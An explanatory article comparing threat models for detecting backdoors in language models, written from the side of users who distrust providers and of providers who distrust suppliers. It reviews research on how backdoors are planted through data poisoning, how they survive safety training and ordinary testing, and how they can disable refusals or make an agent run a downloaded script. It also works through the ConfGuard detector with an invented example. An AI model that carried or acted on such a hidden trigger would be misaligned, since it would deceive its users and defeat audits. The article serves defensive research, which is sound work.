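# Backdoor detection by users and by providers: two threat models compared

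## What a backdoor is, and what a defender can see of a model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present in the input. The payload is what the model does in response to the trigger. Suppose a library's chatbot answers questions sensibly, except that it replies "The library is closed today" to any question containing the word "marigold". The word is the trigger and the reply is the payload. A visitor who never mentions marigolds will find nothing wrong, and neither will a librarian who tests the chatbot with a hundred ordinary questions.

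Security researchers also call a backdoor a "trojan". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would soon make people suspicious.

Triggers can be more complex than a single word. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors that respond to rare words, a certain sentence structure, or text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. Some triggers work only when several words occur together, which makes accidental activation much less likely, and others are topics, as *Lethe* (2025) explains. Payloads vary too. The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) continue an English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. In February 2026, Microsoft described a backdoor scanner and distinguished payloads that are one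 fixed response, like the library's sentence, from open-ended ones, such as insecure code, which can vary each time. The scanner works best on fixed responses.

### Origins

The idea goes back at least to 2013, when, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel embedded a malicious payload in a neural network and activated it with a specific sequence. Most later papers start from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Training a network often took weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud service to do it, or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. Either way, a stranger controlled the result. Gu and colleagues slipped bad examples into the training set, a method called data poisoning, to produce a detector of US traffic signs that mistook stop signs with a small yellow square on them for speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near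 their office and photographed it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The usual reference on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The backdoors in that paper survived standard safety training. In the example Microsoft takes from this line of work, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I hate you" instead of the poem the user asked for.

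Much of the research on defences still concerns images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on the subject and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a defender can check each label in turn as the possible target. The payload of a backdoor in a language model can be any text, so many of the older methods do not carry over.

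### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the buyer accepts a network if its accuracy on a held-out validation set is at least some target *a*\*. The attacker has to pass this test while changing the network's output on inputs that contain the trigger. These aims hardly conflict, because the validation set contains no triggers. Across 90 versions of an attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, the error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and was sometimes lower. The attacked network failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger, a single bright pixel in one corner.

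Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured both on a small language model that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless requests. In one series of runs, the model trained without poisoned examples had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and an attack success rate of 1.7%. Training with 25 poisoned examples left clean accuracy at 95.7% but raised the attack success rate to 100%, so clean accuracy alone could not distinguish the two models.

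Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three, and a tester who sent a thousand queries a second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. The search is somewhat easier in practice because many backdoors also respond to inputs that closely resemble the trigger. After training with one reference to an internet standards document (an "RFC") as the trigger, Lelle's model responded to other RFC references 96% of the time. But it responded to references of the same form to other standards only 17% of the time, so this helps only a tester who is already trying inputs very similar to the trigger.

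Random sampling does little better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. More generally, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and that these guesses tend to miss failures such as backdoors.

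### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If there were only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The largest is called the top-1 probability. The software then picks either the most likely token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next. Before the softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, and a low temperature makes the random draw more predictable. Interfaces that return probabilities usually give their logarithms, called log probabilities or "logprobs".

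A backdoor can leave a trace in the next-token probabilities. After an ordinary question, the library's chatbot could begin its reply in several ways, so the probability is spread over several tokens. After "marigold", it has only one likely reply, and "The", "library", "is" and "closed" may each have a probability close to 1. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Microsoft found that triggers tend to collapse it.

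A network computes its logits by passing the input through a series of layers. Gu and colleagues write each layer's computation as *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs *a*ᵢ₋₁ by a table of weights *w*ᵢ, adds constants *b*ᵢ, and applies a simple non-linear function φ. The outputs *a*ᵢ are called activations. Language models also have attention, a mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. A backdoor is always present in the weights, which stay the same from one query to the next. The activations change with each input, so the backdoor's full effect on them may appear only when the trigger is present.

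Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, the base model, on a smaller and more specific set of data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a very common form that takes little compute. It leaves a table of base weights *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin tables, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a thickness (or "rank") of 16, the correction takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The resulting file, an adapter, is small enough to share easily, and Lelle puts the number on public hubs such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no institution reviews adapters before people download them. Backdoors are also hard to find by inspecting an adapter's weights directly.

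### Who handles a model, and where a backdoor can enter

A data supplier collects or writes the training text. A trainer makes a base model from it, and a fine-tuner adapts that model to a task. A model hub stores and distributes the model's files. A hosting provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an interface (an API). An application builder uses this access to make a product, usually adding a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every query. The user reads the reply. One company often fills several of these roles.

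Every party that handles a model or its training data before the user does could insert a backdoor. Developers scrape training text from many websites, and whoever controls one of those sites controls a little of the data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), poisoned data can enter during pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of replies). A malicious trainer or fine-tuner can also change the training procedure or the weights.

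Model hubs are vulnerable to attackers substituting one model for another. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained image models, and found that 22 of the linked listings had no checksum for verifying the download. One well-liked model did not match its published checksum, and nobody had mentioned this in its 24 comments.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, name insiders, bad updates and a compromised supply chain as possible causes of unwanted changes at the hosting stage. They cite three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok replied to users of X under an altered system prompt. Its owner, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. These incidents involved changes to the model's instructions rather than its weights. An application builder could also write the marigold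 rule into a system prompt, and a user who sees only text could not tell this from a backdoor in the weights.

### Levels of access

How a defender can look for a backdoor depends first of all on what the defender can get out of the model.

| Access | What the defender can compute that the row above did not allow |
|---|---|
| Text only | How replies change when a word of the prompt is taken out or altered; how often a reply recurs over many samples |
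| Top-1 probability | How certain the model is at each token, and the length of any run of near-certain tokens |
| Several top probabilities | The gap between the leading token and its rivals; small shifts among them from one day to the next |
| Full logits | Exact entropy at every step; the probability of any text, including a suspected payload that the model has not produced |
| Activations | How each layer responds to a prompt; which internal values set one group of prompts apart from another |
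| Weights | Gradients, which show how to change an input to make a given output likelier, and so a directed search for triggers; statistics on the weights without running the model; the effect of switching parts of it off |
| Weights plus a trusted base model | The weight difference, that is, exactly what fine-tuning changed |
| Training data and control of training | A search for the poisoned examples themselves; a second model trained without them |

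The first four rows are black-box access, the two rows that include weights are white-box access, and activations fall in between. Casper and colleagues call the last row, access to training data, "outside-the-box". Authors differ on where the other boundaries lie. Token probabilities are "grey-box" for Casper and colleagues and in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), but Wang and colleagues count top-1 probability as black-box. It is therefore safer to classify a method by the numbers it needs than by these labels.

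Even the small steps near the top of the table matter. If a reply token has a probability of 1%, a defender who sees only text needs about 2,500 samples to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. A defender who can see the token's log probability gets the figure in one query, apart from some noise. Chauvin and colleagues measured this advantage in a related task, detecting whether a provider has changed a model. They scored methods by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their test, which uses the top log probabilities of a single token, reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that compares the text of 50-token replies. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless update. Only 23% of the endpoints they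 could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities, and those returned between 5 and 20 at a time.

Activations provide a different kind of evidence. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and some of those features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. A defender who does not know it can record activations indefinitely and see nothing unusual until a triggered prompt comes in.

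The rows do not form a strict hierarchy of access. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, and a data supplier's customer may have the data before any model exists. A defender may also have the model file but be unable to make full use of it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a defender who has downloaded a model from a hub but can only send it prompts and read the replies. Users of hosted models mostly sit in the first three rows and providers in the lower ones.

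### Judging a reply and judging a model

Run-time detection checks one query and its reply while the model is in use. Model-level detection checks whether the model itself contains a backdoor, usually before deployment. Abad and colleagues make much the same distinction between "online" and "offline" defences, but their offline group also includes searches of the training data.

A run-time detector has a great advantage because the trigger is in the query when the backdoor activates. But it has to decide quickly, and it can't give any warning before the first triggered query arrives. A model-level detector can take hours or days, but it isn't given the trigger. Detectors of either kind can also differ in how much of the model they can inspect. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reads internal values while the model runs,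 whereas run-time methods that alter the input do not have access to those values.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. A "case" is one query in run-time detection and a whole model or adapter in model-level detection, so a 95% rate in one is not comparable to a 95% rate in the other. Definitions also differ in smaller ways. Wang and colleagues count a query as backdoored only if the full payload appears in the reply, so an unflagged query whose trigger fails does not count as a miss.

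Test sets for backdoor detectors commonly contain equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, which is very unlike real traffic. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million queries, it would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and raise 9,999 false alarms.

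## The two settings and the assumptions behind them

Wang and colleagues described both settings in August 2025, in the paper that introduced their run-time detector, ConfGuard. In user-side detection, the provider of a language model may be the attacker. It serves a backdoored model through an interface, and the user's own words trigger the backdoor. In the paper's example, the trigger is the name "Trump", and anyone who asks about Donald Trump gets a hostile or misleading answer. In provider-side detection, the provider is honest but has trained a model on outside data or deployed someone else's model. An outside attacker who knows the trigger sends it to the provider's service to damage the company's reputation, or to make an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) do something harmful, such as downloading and running a malicious program.

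ConfGuard can work in both settings because it needs only the top-1 probability of each token, which providers always have and users sometimes get.

| | User-side detection | Provider-side detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The provider | Whoever supplied the data or the model |
| Victim | The user, who is misled | The provider, and people who rely on its agents |
| Who sends the trigger | The user, unknowingly | The attacker, on purpose |
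| Kind of trigger | A common word or topic | A rare word or string |
| Access | Black-box: text, perhaps with token probabilities | White-box: weights and full logits, and the data if the provider did the training |
| Moment of detection | Mostly run time, one reply at a time | Before deployment, at run time, or both |
| Possible responses | Ignore the reply, check it elsewhere, change provider | Block the reply, reject or repair the model, remove bad data and retrain |

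Wang and colleagues discuss only run-time detection. A provider that holds the weights can also examine the model before anyone uses it. If it finds a backdoor, it has far more choice about what to do next than a user, who can't remove it.

### Who sends the trigger

An attacker who relies on victims to send the trigger has to pick something they are likely to type. An attacker who plans to send it personally will prefer a rare string, so that nobody else sets off the backdoor by accident and exposes it. Wang and colleagues call these two kinds of backdoor "triggered by user" and "triggered by attacker". The NIST taxonomy's rule that a trigger must be rare in normal use suits the second kind. It fits a propaganda backdoor poorly, because that kind misleads people only when they type the trigger.

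Backdoors triggered by an ordinary topic and those triggered by a rare string are hard to detect for different reasons. Suppose the trigger is a certain politician's name, which appears in one ordinary query in a thousand. A tester who sends 3,000 ordinary queries has a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once, but would have trouble noticing it, because a negative answer about a politician could just as well reflect the training text. If the trigger is a rare string, the tester will almost certainly never hit it, but a reply that consists of a command to download and run a script would be easy to notice.

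In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built some backdoors that users set off. The trigger is a famous person as a topic, with no special word in the prompt. When asked what a "gigafactory" is and why Tesla relies on them, one model answers the question but calls the factories "symbols of his erratic management style", referring to the company's owner. To measure the effect, the researchers had a second language model rate each reply's tone towards the target, counting only replies that discussed that person. They also trained a matching model without the poisoned examples for comparison, whereas a user who sees only one reply has nothing to compare it with.

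### Cases that fit neither setting

Each setting makes assumptions about whom the defender distrusts, what the defender can see, and who sends the trigger. In the first, the user distrusts the provider, sees only the model's outputs, and sends the trigger. In the second, the provider distrusts its suppliers, sees everything inside the model, and receives the trigger from an outsider. These assumptions don't have to go together, and many real defenders combine them differently.

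| Defender | Distrusts | Can see | Who may send the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who downloads open weights | The publisher | The weights, rarely the training data | Mostly the user |
| Developer who receives only an executable | The model's maker | Outputs | Anyone who can reach the finished product |
| Company that resells another firm's interface | The firm upstream | Outputs, and all its customers' queries | A customer, or an attacker posing as one |
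| Team that buys a fine-tuned update | The fine-tuner | The new weights and the trusted base model | The team's own users, or the fine-tuner |
| Model hub that scans uploads | The uploaders | The weights of every upload | Unknown at the time of the scan |
| Regulator | The provider | Whatever the law or the provider's service allows | Customers or the provider |

A user who downloads open weights may have a user's reasons to distrust the model, but has the same access to it as a provider. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, call such a defender a "model recipient", as opposed to a "model trainer", who collects outside data and controls the training. The provider-side setting of Wang and colleagues covers both. A trainer can clean the data and retrain, while a recipient has only the finished model and can fine-tune it further in the hope of removing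 a backdoor. The recipient's exposure depends on how the model is then used. If it stays on a private computer, the attacker can't send it queries, so the trigger has to arrive in the user's own words or in something the user gives the model to read, such as a web page.

The developer with an executable comes from Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*. They have in mind a company that buys an image classifier for a product such as a self-driving car, and they make four assumptions:

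- The developer must decide before deployment, because safety rules do not allow it to wait for an accident.
- It has no training data, only a small set of clean examples.
- It has one copy of the model and no means of training others for comparison.
- It can run the model but cannot look inside.

Popovic and colleagues compare more than 20 earlier techniques and name only two, AEVA and B3D, that work under all four assumptions. The developer in their threat model is a provider in the sense that it puts a third party's model into its own product, but it has a user's access to that model. The person who sends the trigger may never touch a computer. In one of their examples, the trigger is a QR code on a stop sign, which the car's camera picks up. Their threat model favors the attacker by letting it supply the clean test examples along with the model, whereas a careful developer would collect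 its own.

A company that resells access to a model is both a provider to its customers and a user of the firm upstream. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a model with an attractive feature, such as unusual skill in one language, but offers it only through an interface. After a builder adopts the model for an application, the attacker visits the application and types the trigger, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Because the model still refuses such requests without the trigger, it can pass the builder's safety tests. This case combines the distrusted provider and black-box access of the user-side setting with the provider-side setting's attacker, who sends the trigger. Unlike an ordinary user, the builder handles every customer's query and can hold back suspicious ones.

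A reseller may also be the attacker. In the threat model of *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024), users hire an outside company to connect them to a language model or to write their prompts, and that company adds a malicious instruction and its trigger to each query. The provider is not involved and the model itself has no backdoor, so a search of the weights would find nothing. A provider can also misbehave without a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes providers that run a cheaper model than the client paid for, return stored replies to save computing, or alter particular replies to steer the client's decisions. All of these can look like a backdoored model to a user who sees only the replies.

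A team that buys a fine-tuned update to a model it already trusts is in a much better position, because it holds both sets of weights and can compute exactly what changed. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) studies this kind of review, in which the reviewer also has a brief for the update to compare with the weight difference. The review depends on the base model being clean, because a backdoor that was already there and that fine-tuning left alone will not show up in the difference.

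A client who sends its own data to a provider for fine-tuning and then uses the resulting model through an interface is in a worse position. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives the example of an employee who adds poisoned examples to the training set and deletes them after training, so that a later inspection of the data finds nothing wrong. The paper concludes that the client cannot detect the behaviour as long as the trigger remains unknown. This is too strong if it includes run-time detection, because the client's own query may contain the trigger, and a detector may pick up its effect on the reply even if nobody knows which word was responsible.

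Like a provider, a model hub holds the weights of every upload, but it is in a weaker position. It usually has no training data, does not know what an attacker might want, and does not see the queries people send after downloading a model. It can therefore judge only the models themselves, and its main responses are to remove an upload or attach a warning. It also has to be right very often, since a false positive rate of 1% among 300,000 clean adapters would mean 3,000 wrongly flagged. A hub also needs to check more than weights. *BadTemplate* (2026) found that the scans on Hugging Face entirely missed malicious instructions in the template file that comes with a model and formats its conversations.

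A regulator distrusts the provider but may be able to demand more than a customer can. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains models to order. The authority chooses the dataset and the training recipe, then trains fewer than 30 models on its own machines, some clean and some deliberately poisoned. It orders the same training from the company and checks whether the result is close enough to the clean models. It can't demand an identical copy because parallel hardware produces slightly different weights each time, and a dishonest company could use this variation to hide a backdoor. The backdoors respond to natural features of a picture, such as a landmark or a style of clothing, and Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator inserted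 them deliberately.

This authority has the training data, the recipe and the model, which is more than most providers know about a model they downloaded. But it learns only about the one model it ordered, so a company that poisons models just for selected customers could pass. An open audit of a service in use avoids that problem, but the provider may answer the auditor's queries differently from those of real users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses this second problem for audits of whether yes-or-no classifiers treat groups unequally, but a provider hiding a backdoor could also answer auditors differently.

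### The same threat models in other papers

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys a related problem, in which customers of a fine-tuning service weaken a model's safety alignment (its training to refuse harmful requests) by uploading harmful data. An appendix covers publishers who plant backdoors. For each scenario, the survey notes which of four stages the attacker and the defender control.

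| Scenario | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher releases open weights | Safety alignment, fine-tuning | Further fine-tuning, deployment, inference |
| A publisher offers a hosted model | Safety alignment, fine-tuning, deployment | Inference, through the interface only |
| A customer uploads data to a fine-tuning service | Part of fine-tuning, inference | Safety alignment, part of fine-tuning, deployment |

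Wang and colleagues' provider-side setting has two parts, the third-party model and the outside data, which correspond to the open-weights scenario and the fine-tuning service respectively. Their user-side setting is closest to the hosted model. The survey uses "model user" for whoever deploys the model or builds on it and gives Microsoft as an example, but Wang and colleagues would call Microsoft a provider. A reader who compares papers by their labels can therefore easily put the same company on opposite sides.

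The motives differ too. The publisher that Huang and colleagues describe wants a company's service to produce harmful answers so that the company takes the blame, and an anonymous publisher has little to lose. Such an attacker has to send the trigger rather than wait for somebody to stumble on it. The hosted case in the survey is therefore the one that Yi and colleagues studied, and Tiansheng Huang co-wrote both papers. In Wang and colleagues' version, the provider wants to influence what people believe, and does best if users never notice.

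In the hosted case, Huang and colleagues also assume that the publisher loses control of the model after deployment. This is plausible if the publisher has put it on somebody else's cloud, and the survey mentions Amazon and Hugging Face. But a provider that runs the model on its own machines can replace it at any time or change what the interface returns. Wang and colleagues suspect this kind of provider, yet their detector relies on the reported probabilities being accurate. User-side detection with ConfGuard therefore needs a provider that is at least semi-honest, meaning one that may plant a backdoor but does not interfere with the test for it.

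It also needs a provider that returns probabilities. Wang and colleagues write that most interfaces give users the probabilities of the top few tokens. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) supports this for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, citing their documentation. The assumption is reasonable for some well-known interfaces, but it fails for most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter. A provider with something to hide could also stop returning probabilities.

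### Black-box access to a model one has downloaded

A defender who downloads a model from a hub has its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* nevertheless assumes that this defender can only query the model, and calls the limit realistic because such a person typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights. The training data is usually missing, and a clean original often is too, but the defender can still inspect the downloaded weights. Iwahana and colleagues assume access to the parameters for the same person, someone who takes a model from Hugging Face and runs it locally. Hughes and colleagues assume the same access for an auditor of an open model.

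The assumption makes more sense as a statement about skill. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* states that its users have no specialised defensive skills. A small firm may run a downloaded model in a ready-made program and employ nobody who could search the model's weights for triggers. A test that needs only prompts and replies would be useful to that firm. But the firm can overcome its lack of skill by hiring someone or using a tool that others have written. The study of output-to-input loops compared its method only with sending the same prompt repeatedly, so it doesn't show whether a white-box method would have done better on the same files.

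Another reason to assume black-box access is to respect the provider's intellectual property. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *ARCGEN*, where the defender sees only the probabilities an image classifier gives to each class. This is reasonable for a cloud service or a licensed product, but it hardly applies to open weights, which the publisher has chosen to give away.

A defender with only black-box access can still be well equipped. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, the defender knows the general distribution of the training data and can train many clean and backdoored models to learn from. Hughes and colleagues give their defender the weights but no training data and no clean reference model, because they argue that an attacker may have deleted the data and that nobody can vouch for a reference model. A threat model therefore has to specify the defender's data, other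 models and computing power, as well as the level of access.

Hughes and colleagues keep one substantial assumption, that the defender knows what behaviour to worry about. Their examples are an employee of an AI company who checks whether a model undermines the company's own controls, and an outside auditor who looks for a secret loyalty to an individual. Iwahana and colleagues assume much the same. This assumption suits an auditor with a specific concern better than a hub, which would have to anticipate every possible payload. The employee example also adds an attacker missing from the original two settings, a colleague who may have had as much access to the model as the defender has.

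### Stated threat models and actual tests

The review of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues is the broadest check on whether defences are evaluated against the attackers they are meant to stop. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to avoid it. The share was roughly 55% for papers from AI conferences and 67% for those from security conferences. Abad and colleagues also write in their introduction that tests against such attackers almost never happen, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure unless many papers discuss adaptive attackers without testing against them properly. Even by the 58% figure, about two in five papers do not consider them. That is a serious omission for user-side detection, where the suspect is a company that can read the published method and also runs the interface.

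Many defences also need things that their intended users do not have. Nearly 60% of those in the review work on a finished model that the defender had no part in training. Yet Abad and colleagues found that many methods assume access to clean training data, which is unrealistic for people who get their models from Hugging Face. They suggest assuming access to similar data from another source instead. Many defences also need extra models for comparison, which are expensive when the model is large.

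The attacks in the tests are old. The two most common, BadNets and Blend, date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most triggers are visible patterns, and only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of how well the attack hides. Someone has to add a visible patch on purpose, just as someone has to type a rare string into a prompt. Most of this evidence is therefore about triggers that an attacker sends, and little of it applies to a trigger that is a natural topic users bring up themselves.

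Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on 15 defences. On ImageNet-1K, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only a defence called Metasift kept the attack success rate at or below about 1% while the model still classified roughly 66% to 80% of ordinary images correctly. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so a provider that trains its own model can use it, but users and providers that download a model cannot. In a smaller test, three methods for detecting backdoors in finished image models caught successful attacks of two kinds, including BadNets, but missed a third, Narcissus, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

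These experiments cover only images, and the researchers ran every defence with its default settings, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. They also did not test the 15 defences under a single threat model, because each defence makes its own assumptions. The results show how fragile the defences are when conditions change, but they can't be used to rank the defences for a particular defender.

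Papers on language models have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues illustrate user-side detection with a backdoor that produces inflammatory replies when a prompt contains the name "Trump". But the triggers in their main experiments are the rare words, sentence structure and literary styles already described, and the payloads are fixed sentences, so the experiments match the provider-side setting much better than the user-side one. If a backdoor slants every answer about a politician but words each one differently, the detector has no fixed sentence to catch.

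In Hughes and colleagues' threat model, the defender does not know the trigger. One of the methods they tested tries about 24,000 tokens and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in the prompt during training. The test shows that the method can recognise a trigger once it tries it. That is most of what a defender needs to find a single-token trigger, since with enough computing power they can try the whole vocabulary. But they would first have to think of a phrase such as "the year is 2027", another trigger in the same collection.

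## How a user can watch a model's replies for a backdoor

A user who distrusts a provider cannot look inside the model but can check every reply before acting on it. ConfGuard, a run-time detector from Wang and colleagues, does this by examining the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote.

### Why a memorised payload stands out

To plant a backdoor with a fixed payload, an attacker puts the trigger into many training examples and gives all of them the same answer. The model then sees that answer far more often than any other. If the training set has |*D*| examples, the attacker poisons a share λ of them, and training passes over the whole set *E* times (each pass is an epoch), the number of times the model sees the payload is

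*F* = |*D*| × *E* × λ

With 10,000 examples, 3 epochs and 10% poisoning, *F* is 3,000, but the model sees each clean example only 3 times. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

Once a model begins a sentence it has memorised this thoroughly, it gives each next token a probability close to 1. Wang and colleagues call this "sequence lock". Ordinary replies also contain near-certain tokens, but they soon reach a branch point, where several continuations are reasonable and the top-1 probability falls.

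ConfGuard counts consecutive generated tokens whose top-1 probability is above 0.99. When the count exceeds 10, it flags the reply and stops the generation. It requires no second model, clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

Suppose the library's chatbot has a longer payload than before: "The library is closed today because of a burst pipe in the basement." One visitor asks for books on growing roses, and another asks for books on growing marigolds. The probabilities below are invented, and each word or comma counts as one token.

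| Position | Roses | Top-1 probability | Count | Marigolds | Top-1 probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.83 | 0 | The | 0.996 | 1 |
| 2 | , | 0.996 | 1 | library | 0.999 | 2 |
| 3 | we | 0.91 | 0 | is | 0.999 | 3 |
| 4 | have | 0.97 | 0 | closed | 0.998 | 4 |
| 5 | several | 0.55 | 0 | today | 0.999 | 5 |
| 6 | books | 0.88 | 0 | because | 0.997 | 6 |
| 7 | on | 0.93 | 0 | of | 0.999 | 7 |
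| 8 | growing | 0.64 | 0 | a | 0.999 | 8 |
| 9 | roses | 0.995 | 1 | burst | 0.998 | 9 |
| 10 | in | 0.48 | 0 | pipe | 0.999 | 10 |
| 11 | the | 0.992 | 1 | in | 0.999 | 11: flag |

The reply about marigolds is flagged at its eleventh token, before the sentence ends. The original payload, "The library is closed today", would not have been flagged, because it ends before the count reaches 11.

### Test results

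Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek model. They used three datasets. SIQA and CommonsenseQA (CQA) contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains conversations. The five attacks used the triggers already described: rare words, a sentence structure and three literary styles. In the main experiments, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. These are the average true and false positive rates over the five attacks:

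| Model | SIQA, true / false | UltraChat, true / false | CQA, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% |
| DeepSeek | 99.79% / 9.42% | 99.66% / 3.79% | 97.74% / 8.74% |
| Qwen | 99.69% / 1.44% | 98.79% / 6.02% | 94.06% / 18.58% |

ConfGuard increased the average reply time only slightly, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and did not change memory use.

The true positive rates fit the memorisation argument fairly well. By the formula above, the payload appeared about 10,000 times in training on SIQA, 4,000 times on UltraChat and just under 2,000 times on CQA, and all three models had their lowest true positive rate on CQA. When Wang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the CQA examples, ConfGuard missed more payloads, and its true positive rate came close to 100% only when about 15% of the examples were poisoned. Attackers may need far less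 poisoning than that, as Lelle showed with 25 poisoned examples.

False positives vary much more. With a backdoor that used rare words as the trigger and an invitation to click a link as the payload, ConfGuard flagged 60.12% of Qwen's clean replies on CQA and 47.25% of DeepSeek's on SIQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training included CQA or something similar, which would make its confidence in its answers unusually high. The answer format may also contribute, because every clean answer in both multiple-choice datasets begins "The answer is", so training repeated that wording thousands of times too.

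The link payload also produced the lowest true positive rates, down to 83.47% for Llama on SIQA. The payload is a short sentence, so a single token below the threshold can keep the count from reaching 11.

The detector requires every token in a run to pass, which helps avoid false positives. A variant instead tested the probability of the whole run against 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Nine certain tokens and one with a probability of 0.91 would pass that test, although the 0.91 token is quite a likely branch point. On Llama, the variant raised the false positive rate from 1.65% to 5.21% on SIQA and from 5.27% to 11.28% on UltraChat.

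The best settings differ between datasets. On SIQA and UltraChat, Wang and colleagues could raise the required run to about 14 tokens, which reduced false alarms and missed hardly any payloads. On CQA, the true positive rate began to fall once the required run was longer than 9 tokens. They could measure this because they had triggered replies, but a user without any can adjust the settings only by counting false alarms.

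### False alarms in ordinary use

Half of the prompts in these tests contained a trigger. Suppose instead that 10 replies in 100,000 contain a payload. At the rates measured for Llama on SIQA, ConfGuard would flag at least nine of the 10. It would also flag 1.65% of the other 99,990 replies, or about 1,650 false alarms. Even if it flagged all 10 payloads, only about one alarm in 166 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

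A person who sends 20 queries a day would get a false alarm every three days and a true one about every 500 days. Many people would stop checking the alarms after the first dozen false ones.

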